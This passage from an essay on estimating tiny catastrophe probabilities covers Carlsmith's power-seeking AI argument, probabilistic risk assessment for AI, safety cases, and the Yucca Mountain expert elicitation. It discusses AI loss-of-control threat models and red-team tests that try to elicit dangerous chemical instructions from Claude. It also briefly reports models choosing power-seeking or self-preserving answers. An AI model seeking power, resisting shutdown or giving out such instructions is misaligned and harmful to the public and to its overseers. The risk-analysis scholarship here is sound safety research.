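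Finally, the product leaves out every other way the same outcome could happen. A developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system too limited to meet Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. The product also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm.

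*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects more broadly that Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe, when one could equally ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice matters a great deal if people tend to give every step a similar, fairly high probability. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets a 26% chance of catastrophe if all six are required for catastrophe, but a 74% chance if all six are required for safety.

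### Why a longer list of routes gives a higher total

When any one of several routes would be enough, an analyst adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the estimate can come out too high instead of too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this problem. Suppose an analyst lists 20 independent ways in which AI could kill most of humanity and rounds the chance of each up to 1%. The total is 18%, but if each really has a chance of 1 in 10,000, the total should be 0.2%.

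The total can rise even if people don't round up. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself. If A and B are the only possibilities, the judged probability of A is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)), where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Breaking a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

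Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 19, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 5%. If the question instead lists engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with a support of 0.7, the total support for catastrophe is 2.1 and the judged probability rises to about 10%. The theory doesn't determine whether the longer list corrected an oversight or exaggerated the danger.

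Routes missing from a list have the opposite effect. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. Some participants saw a tree with several major branches removed. They should have added the whole missing share to the branch for all other problems, but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

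Someone who estimates AI risk with five named threats and a branch for "anything else" will therefore probably assign too little probability to that last branch. Adding a sixth threat is likely to raise the total risk estimate, even if "anything else" was already supposed to include it.

### Replacing each number with a range

Carlsmith's premises are so uncertain that a single number for each may seem misleadingly precise. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (first posted under the name Froolow), Bates instead gives each step a distribution of values. A computer can draw a random value for each step from its distribution, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution for the final risk. Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but the essay's main claim is that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

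Replacing each step's single estimate with a distribution doesn't by itself lower the mean risk. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. If the two probabilities are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is also 25%, because the mean of a product of independent probabilities always equals the product of their means. Their median is only 9%, and the 81% case pulls the mean above the other three. If the two probabilities are always high or low together, the product is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

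Most of the dispute is therefore about which kind of average to report. Bates thinks means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The original post, *Dissolving AI Risk*, used the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. One commenter asked whether any meaning of probability would justify averaging over possible worlds this way. Another thought it was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally competent people, with exceptions.

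The first commenter's doubt is well founded. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, their probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 15%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2%. If they used 2% to decide how much to spend on prevention, they would be acting as though the 30% case were much less likely than they believe. Bates can be right that the risk is probably below 3% even if the probability of catastrophe is several times higher.

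### Adapting nuclear methods to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have tried to make the splitting more systematic by borrowing from the PRA that engineers use for reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* provides a spreadsheet for assessing a particular AI system. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and points of contact with the world, along with the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they use capability tests, attempts to make the system misbehave, incident records and expert opinion to write scenarios that lead step by step to harm.

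For a simple scenario, assessors might multiply the probability that the system has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Tests can provide evidence about the capability, but the other two probabilities usually depend on judgement. Assessors choose a probability band that covers a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, rather than an exact figure. They also choose one of six levels of harm, the highest of which starts at 500 million deaths. A table then converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9.

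The spreadsheet gives reference events for each band, but some are in the wrong band. It lists being dealt four of a kind in poker under 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the probability in a five-card hand is about 1 in 4,200. It lists rolling two sixes three times in a row under 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the probability is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on the dice example could choose a band a hundred times too high.

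The final scale also hides most of the disagreement about AI. If the harm is in the highest category, a probability of 3% gives level 9, 0.38% gives level 8, and 1 in 30 million gives level 6. The last two are only two levels apart, although one probability is more than 100,000 times the other.

When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. They also report the highest level among the scenarios in each group, which keeps the worst scenario visible but does not give the group's total risk. A hundred separate scenarios with a 1 in 10,000 chance each add up to about 1 in 100, but the reported level would be the same as for a single scenario.

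### From test scores to cyberattack losses

SaferAI has gone further towards numbers, though for money lost to cyberattacks rather than human extinction. Its first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one AI test to one part of a risk model. Later that year SaferAI published a general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state.

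*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from each kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. It splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The figures for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI come from police, government and industry reports, and from judgement where those reports have gaps.

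They then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The problems come from two sets of 40, one based on hacking competitions and the other on real software flaws. No data connect success on these tests to success in real attacks, so this link depends entirely on judgement.

For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

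In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

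On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage makes the total one-eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

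The models estimate average losses rather than the probability of catastrophe, and the experts did not separately judge the chance of an extremely damaging attack. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest modelling extreme losses separately, since decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount.

### When splitting helps

Splitting a risk into steps helps most when the data on the steps are better than the data on the whole, as they are for nuclear plants. For ransomware, the data on the whole can be better, because successful attacks often become public and failed ones rarely do.

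Murray and colleagues' estimate of how many attacks a ten-person ransomware group makes on small companies each year shows the difficulty of splitting a risk into steps. They got 150 from the staff time an attack takes. Public records suggested about 35 successful attacks a year for a group that size, which implies 350 attempts if one in ten succeeds. A third calculation, based on how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated, gave 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. With a 10% success rate, that implies 20 successful attacks a year, well below the 35 suggested by the records, so in this case a direct estimate of successful attacks would have been closer to the data.

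Splitting a risk into steps also requires accounting for how the steps depend on one another. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Each run of their computer simulation takes all its values from a single expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. Someone using Carlsmith's premises could similarly consider different answers to how hard AI is to control, then estimate the later steps separately for each answer.

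Splitting a risk into steps can show where people disagree, even when the total is unreliable. Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 21% and the superforecasters' to 42%, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely that dangerous systems would be possible to build and tempting to deploy. For the last three premises, Carlsmith's product is 25% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%. Some of that gap is about values, since Carlsmith regards the last premise, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a philosophical question. They differ most over whether a trillion dollars' worth of damage would grow into the loss of human control, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%. Evidence about how well people can contain AI systems that have already caused serious harm would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than better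 forecasts of when such systems will arrive.

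## How far can an estimate fall before doubt about the model dominates it?

A calculation can give a probability as small as one in a trillion, but the calculation itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility in an estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

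A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that chance is 1 in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying the reader's two figures gives a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. The total is therefore just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

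The reader's total can't fall below the second term. If the calculated risk fell from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%. Lowering it further would require making the argument more reliable or showing that a flaw in it would be harmless. But when the calculated risk is 10%, the same doubts hardly change the total.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues look for a value of P(not A) in the record of scientific mistakes. Biomedical journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

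An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory but left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99.9% chance of being adequate, given that the ones before are adequate, there is a 99.7% chance that all three are.

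These error rates are hard to transfer to a safety argument because most mistakes don't overturn a conclusion. Counting every slip as a flaw gives a higher P(not A) and a lower P(X|not A) than counting only errors that destroy the argument. Combining the rate of ordinary slips with the danger from a fatal error would exaggerate the risk.

### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared it would create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the Earth into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

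The analysis needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. If a flaw meant even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs would be 3 in a million, 1,500 times the calculated limit.

For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the main worry was microscopic black holes. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the danger, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they were stable, cosmic rays would already have made them without harm, and those from the collider could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely for black holes that don't evaporate. Third, stable,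 neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A number that small can only be the risk assuming the physics is right, because nobody can be that sure an argument is correct.

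Ord and colleagues instead ask how reliable the safety argument would have to be. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without further argument. But not knowing the value isn't evidence that it exceeds 0.15%, so their case is a stronger argument for more work than for any particular estimate of the danger.

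### Would the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the atomic bomb project. The physicist Hans Bethe did the calculation and found ignition extremely unlikely.

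Three in a million, which writers often give as the physicists' estimate of the chance, was the most risk Compton would accept. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with him. In the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Buck's article gives no exact figure for the calculated risk.

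Probably nobody calculated such a probability. When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said Compton had never seen the calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

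The surviving calculation, which Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946, compares how fast heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The losses were always larger, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. The calculation contains no probability, and to turn this margin into one, the physicists would have had to judge how wrong their inputs might be.

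The number has since been misquoted. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than three in a million. A 2025 *Guardian* story, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, repeats the mistake. It reports a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI companies calculate the "Compton constant", their name for the chance that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

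If ignition was "impossible", as Bethe said, then P(X|A) is zero and all the risk is in the second term. That term was not negligible before the first test in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) note in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule ignition out. Bethe also made a weaker claim soon after the war, telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as *Time* reported.

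However, Teller's group had deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen fuses very easily, so a small mistake would not have reversed the result. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s found that fusion was less likely than the group had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a later check at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, in which physicists treated nitrogen as even more reactive and modelled a 375-megaton explosion. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the blast's energy. These checks greatly reduced P(not A), but they came after the first bomb had exploded.

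### Choosing the risk if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest number to estimate. A sensible starting point is the probability a person would give if nobody had made the argument. Someone might put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 in 30 million because an argument has convinced them that AI could never kill everyone. If that argument is wrong, they might fall back on the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38%, or some lower figure of their own. The table gives the resulting second term.

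| Chance the argument is flawed | 3% risk if flawed | 0.38% risk if flawed | 1 in 10,000 risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 330 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 10 million |

People in the 1977 experiment who gave odds of a million to one or more were wrong 10% of the time, so the 10% row is not especially pessimistic. Every entry is above 1 in 30 million. To defend that figure, the person would have to argue, for example, that the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both below about 1 in 5,500.

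Doubt about an argument tends to raise a very small estimate. When an argument gives 1 in 30 million, almost any figure a person might fall back on is higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate close to 100%. An estimate near 50% could just as easily move either way.

A second argument can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million. But two arguments can share a mistaken assumption. If a tenth of the flaws have a shared cause, the floor falls only tenfold. Catastrophe may also be more likely when both arguments are flawed than when one is, because two flawed arguments suggest that nobody understands the subject well.

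### Why this doesn't make every disaster likely

P(X) can never exceed P(X|A) + P(not A), so a 1 in 1,000 doubt about an argument can add at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk, and it adds that much only if a flaw would make disaster certain. The formula therefore doesn't imply that every imaginable disaster deserves a substantial probability, even if nobody can be certain of any argument.

For many events the fallback probability is tiny too. Ord and colleagues note that people could not run lotteries if they were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. A ticket holder may be wrong that the draw is fair, but a rigged draw is no more likely to favour their ticket than anyone else's, so their chance of winning stays about the same.

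Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster and the risks cancel out. With AI, people have proposed mechanisms and disagree about how likely they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm would prohibit almost everything, arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply won't satisfy someone who rejects those probabilities.

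The argument in *Probing the Improbable* could be wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the estimate would then be 0.9 × 1 in a billion (the report's figure) plus 0.1 × 1 in a million (the figure if their argument is right), or about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Why survival is weak evidence

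The fact that none of humanity's many scientific mistakes has destroyed the world is weaker evidence that P(X|not A) is small than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explain why in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Suppose a kind of disaster destroys 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. People on the surviving planet would see no such disaster in their history, just as they would if it were impossible. Earth's survival for nearly 4 billion years therefore doesn't rule out disasters that typically strike every 10,000 years. The original cosmic-ray argument for the Brookhaven collider's safety overlooked this, and the collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed it out.

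Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter. Their survival isn't evidence against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy observers before they saw it coming. But if vacuum decay were common, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, and Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Assuming nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the collider risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

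Adrian Kent disputed this repair too. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he objects that Earth's age is informative only about catastrophes that could also have prevented the planet from forming, which excludes asteroid impacts, for example. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay, where the objection has less force. But Kent also notes that the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions support a factor of only 10, not 1,000. Even if the rest of the argument is right, that would raise the limit on the collider risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 billion a year.

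None of this sets an upper limit on the risk from AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their result does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains that the natural record is also skewed, because catastrophes that would have prevented human evolution can't appear in it. Smaller disasters leave people alive to count them, so Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts these more common events.

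### What testing can add

A developer can also test a system directly, using the same arithmetic as for checking a forecaster's smallest probabilities. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

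After 3,000 clean tests of an AI model, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Prior knowledge can help, but only if it is good. If someone begins by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after n clean trials they should expect only about a 50% chance that the next n will be clean too.

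A language model can answer the same query differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is small. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

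Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The method assumes that the negative logarithm of this minimum probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the fraction of queries becomes ten times smaller. Here the negative base-10 logarithm fell by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should next fall to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, although no query in the test came close to that.

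Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to −log(−log p), then fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test set. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, implies that a straight line should fit if the values have a common type of tail called Gumbel.

They tested this on attempts to get several versions of the AI model Claude to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

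The method did better at predicting what share of queries would exceed a danger threshold that none had exceeded in testing. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Jones and colleagues also forecast, with similar accuracy, how often instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. But a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

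The method can therefore reach rates far below 3/n, but only if the tail keeps its shape. Jones and colleagues tested it on query sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They also assume that the test queries resemble those in real use, but attackers who adapt to the model could make that false. And a harmful answer is only one step towards a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the method to claim a one-in-a-million risk needs to add the chance that one of these assumptions fails.

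### Confidence in a safety case

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) try to quantify how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They distinguish a claim from the confidence in it. For example, if a weather forecaster predicts sunshine, a listener who knows that such forecasts fail one time in 20 can be 95% confident in the prediction.

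Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case arguing that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, a reader needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%. They suspect that developers would struggle to reach 99.3% where a component depends on judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

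Even 95% confidence in the argument leaves a 5% chance that it fails. For the total risk to be below 1 in a million, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails would have to be below 1 in 50,000. If the developer wanted to rely on the argument alone, the chance of error in each of its seven components would have to be about 1 in 7 million.

Barrett and colleagues suggest using AI models in place of a panel of experts to make the confidence figures reproducible, but a panel can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

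A developer could also make a weaker claim than that there is no risk, such as that the chance of cyberattack losses above a stated amount is at most 1%. Readers could be more confident in that claim because fewer mistakes would make it false. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might also help, and they recommend that people outside the company look for flaws. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that one team assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams take turns criticising each other's work.

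## How should experts be asked for a very small probability?

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy wanted to bury highly radioactive waste inside Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has several small volcanoes nearby. The department needed to know the yearly chance that magma would break into the tunnels. The study it commissioned is a well-documented case of experts estimating a probability of about one in tens of millions.

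### The Yucca Mountain study

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes an 18-month project. The organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations, considered more than 70 people and invited 17. Three declined because of possible conflicts of interest and four because of their schedules. The ten who accepted expected to give about 25 days each, and many gave far more. They came from government, universities and private practice, and the organisers told them not to represent their employers' positions.

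The experts first met to decide which data they needed. They then visited the volcanoes, heard researchers present competing models, and had half a day of training in probability. The training exercises showed how people stick too closely to the first number they think of and give ranges that are too narrow. Before interviewing the experts, the organisers rehearsed on a member of their own team.

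Each interview took two days. The interviewers took notes so that the expert could concentrate on answering, and the expert then corrected the written summary. At a final workshop, the ten experts questioned one another's reasoning, saw which of their assumptions had the largest effect on the results, and could then revise their answers. The summaries went through five drafts.

The interviewers asked how many eruptions the region had seen, where the next ones might occur, and how long the underground sheets of magma, called dikes, would be, rather than simply asking for the yearly chance of a hit. Most of the answers were numbers of ordinary size. In a 2008 follow-up, *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, one expert judged that 46% of future events would form a single volcanic cone and 18% would form two.

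For each square kilometre of the region, a computer multiplied the rate of volcanic events by the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository, then added the results. If the region has five events per million years and 1 in 300 would reach the repository, the yearly chance of one reaching it is 1 in 60 million.

The experts gave weights to several possible models, so each ended up with a range as well as a mean. The results in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* are as follows, in chances per billion per year:

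| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087–4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69–18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 0.97–15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32–31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.74–35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0–45 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9–47 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4–41 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6–78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2–74 |
| All ten combined | 15 | 0.54–49 |

The combined mean is 1.5 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in 67 million. That comes to roughly 1 in 6,700 over the 10,000 years the experts considered.

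The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest. Wendell Duffield's and George Thompson's 90% ranges don't overlap, although both had the same data and training. Duffield relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and thought future ones would stay in a nearby basin.

Even so, disagreement between experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest was each expert's own stated uncertainty, the largest part of which came from estimating an eruption rate from so few eruptions. The organisers also drew 1,000 simulated panels from the ten experts and concluded that a new panel would probably have reached a similar result. But every simulated panel came from the same ten people, so this test could not detect a mistake they all shared.

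The result mattered because of a legal threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments*, the Department of Energy (DOE) must leave out of its safety assessment any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year. The threshold determines which events the department has to study further, not how much risk is acceptable. Six of the ten experts had means above it and four had means below it. The combined mean was only 50% above it, so an estimate could have been of the right order of magnitude and still on the wrong side of the threshold.

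Nobody will be able to check the volcanic estimate in any useful time, but it is more credible than a similar number for AI because the experts had dated volcanoes to count. They could also allow for events they had missed. George Walker, for example, considered that there might be up to four times as many hidden events as observed ones. An AI panel could use the same workshops and interviews, but it would have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

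### An expert's own view and the range of defensible views

The organisers closely followed guidelines that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote in 1995 for studies of earthquake risk. Two large American studies in the 1980s had asked experts about earthquakes near nuclear plants. One arranged the experts in six teams that debated at workshops, while the other questioned them individually, held no meetings and kept no record of their technical reasons. Coppersmith and Perman report that these differences in procedure produced different hazard estimates, and the committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

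Under the SSHAC guidelines, a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that well-informed specialists would hold. To achieve this, the guidelines distinguish several roles. A proponent argues for one interpretation. An evaluator weighs all the interpretations, including disliked ones. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution. The same person can act as a proponent and later as an evaluator. At Yucca Mountain, for example, Michael Sheridan presented his own method for mapping where volcanoes might appear, and later gave some weight to a rival method in his assessment.

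The guidelines separate the role of defending a theory from the role of evaluating all of them because scientists who only defend their favourite theories will give ranges that are too narrow. The panel's overall range then depends mostly on who was invited. If everyone evaluates all the theories, replacing one panel member should change the result less.

An interviewer could ask an expert two questions about AI catastrophe: "What is your probability?" and "What range of probabilities could a well-informed colleague defend?" A sceptic might answer 1 in 100,000 to the first and "anything up to 10%" to the second. Recording both answers would show what the sceptic believes and that the sceptic considers other views reasonable.

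It is harder to say who counts as a well-informed colleague on AI catastrophe than on volcanoes, and a whole field can be wrong. The Yucca Mountain panel agreed that its views fairly represented the wider field's, but this was its own judgement. Three of the organisers had also sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, so they were not independent judges of how well the method worked. Regulators and companies have nonetheless kept using the method. Coppersmith later wrote that the SSHAC process had spread to nuclear facilities throughout the United States and in several other countries.

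Few AI researchers would spend 25 days estimating one probability. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is shorter and has some of the same features. Experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss the group's answers, and then answer privately again. The organiser combines the second answers. Experts usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, so that they don't settle on one number and build a narrow range around it. The private second answer lets them change their minds without conceding in front of colleagues. But neither step gives people a better sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million.

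### Techniques for the bottom of the scale

Asking about a rare event can change how likely people think it is. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once a question makes them think about the event. Several techniques might make the answers more reliable, though most have had little testing on probabilities below 1%.

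The interviewer can ask whether the AI risk is higher or lower than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning. In the experiments described earlier, comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but some people just chose the lowest number on the list, so the list should extend well above and well below any plausible answer. Coin tosses have an advantage over lightning because they aren't frightening and can represent a probability of any size. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, of twenty about 1 in a million, and of 25 about 1 in 34 million. It is unclear whether people find long runs of heads any easier to imagine.

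In a comment on the institute's post, Stan Pinsent suggested first asking people whether their probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then asking them to narrow it down. This directs their attention to the order of magnitude, which matters most. But a list of bands is also a scale, and the psychiatric experiments showed that people may answer according to position on the scale. An organiser could start half the experts at 10% and work down, and start the other half at 1 in 10 million and work up. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the starting point affected them.

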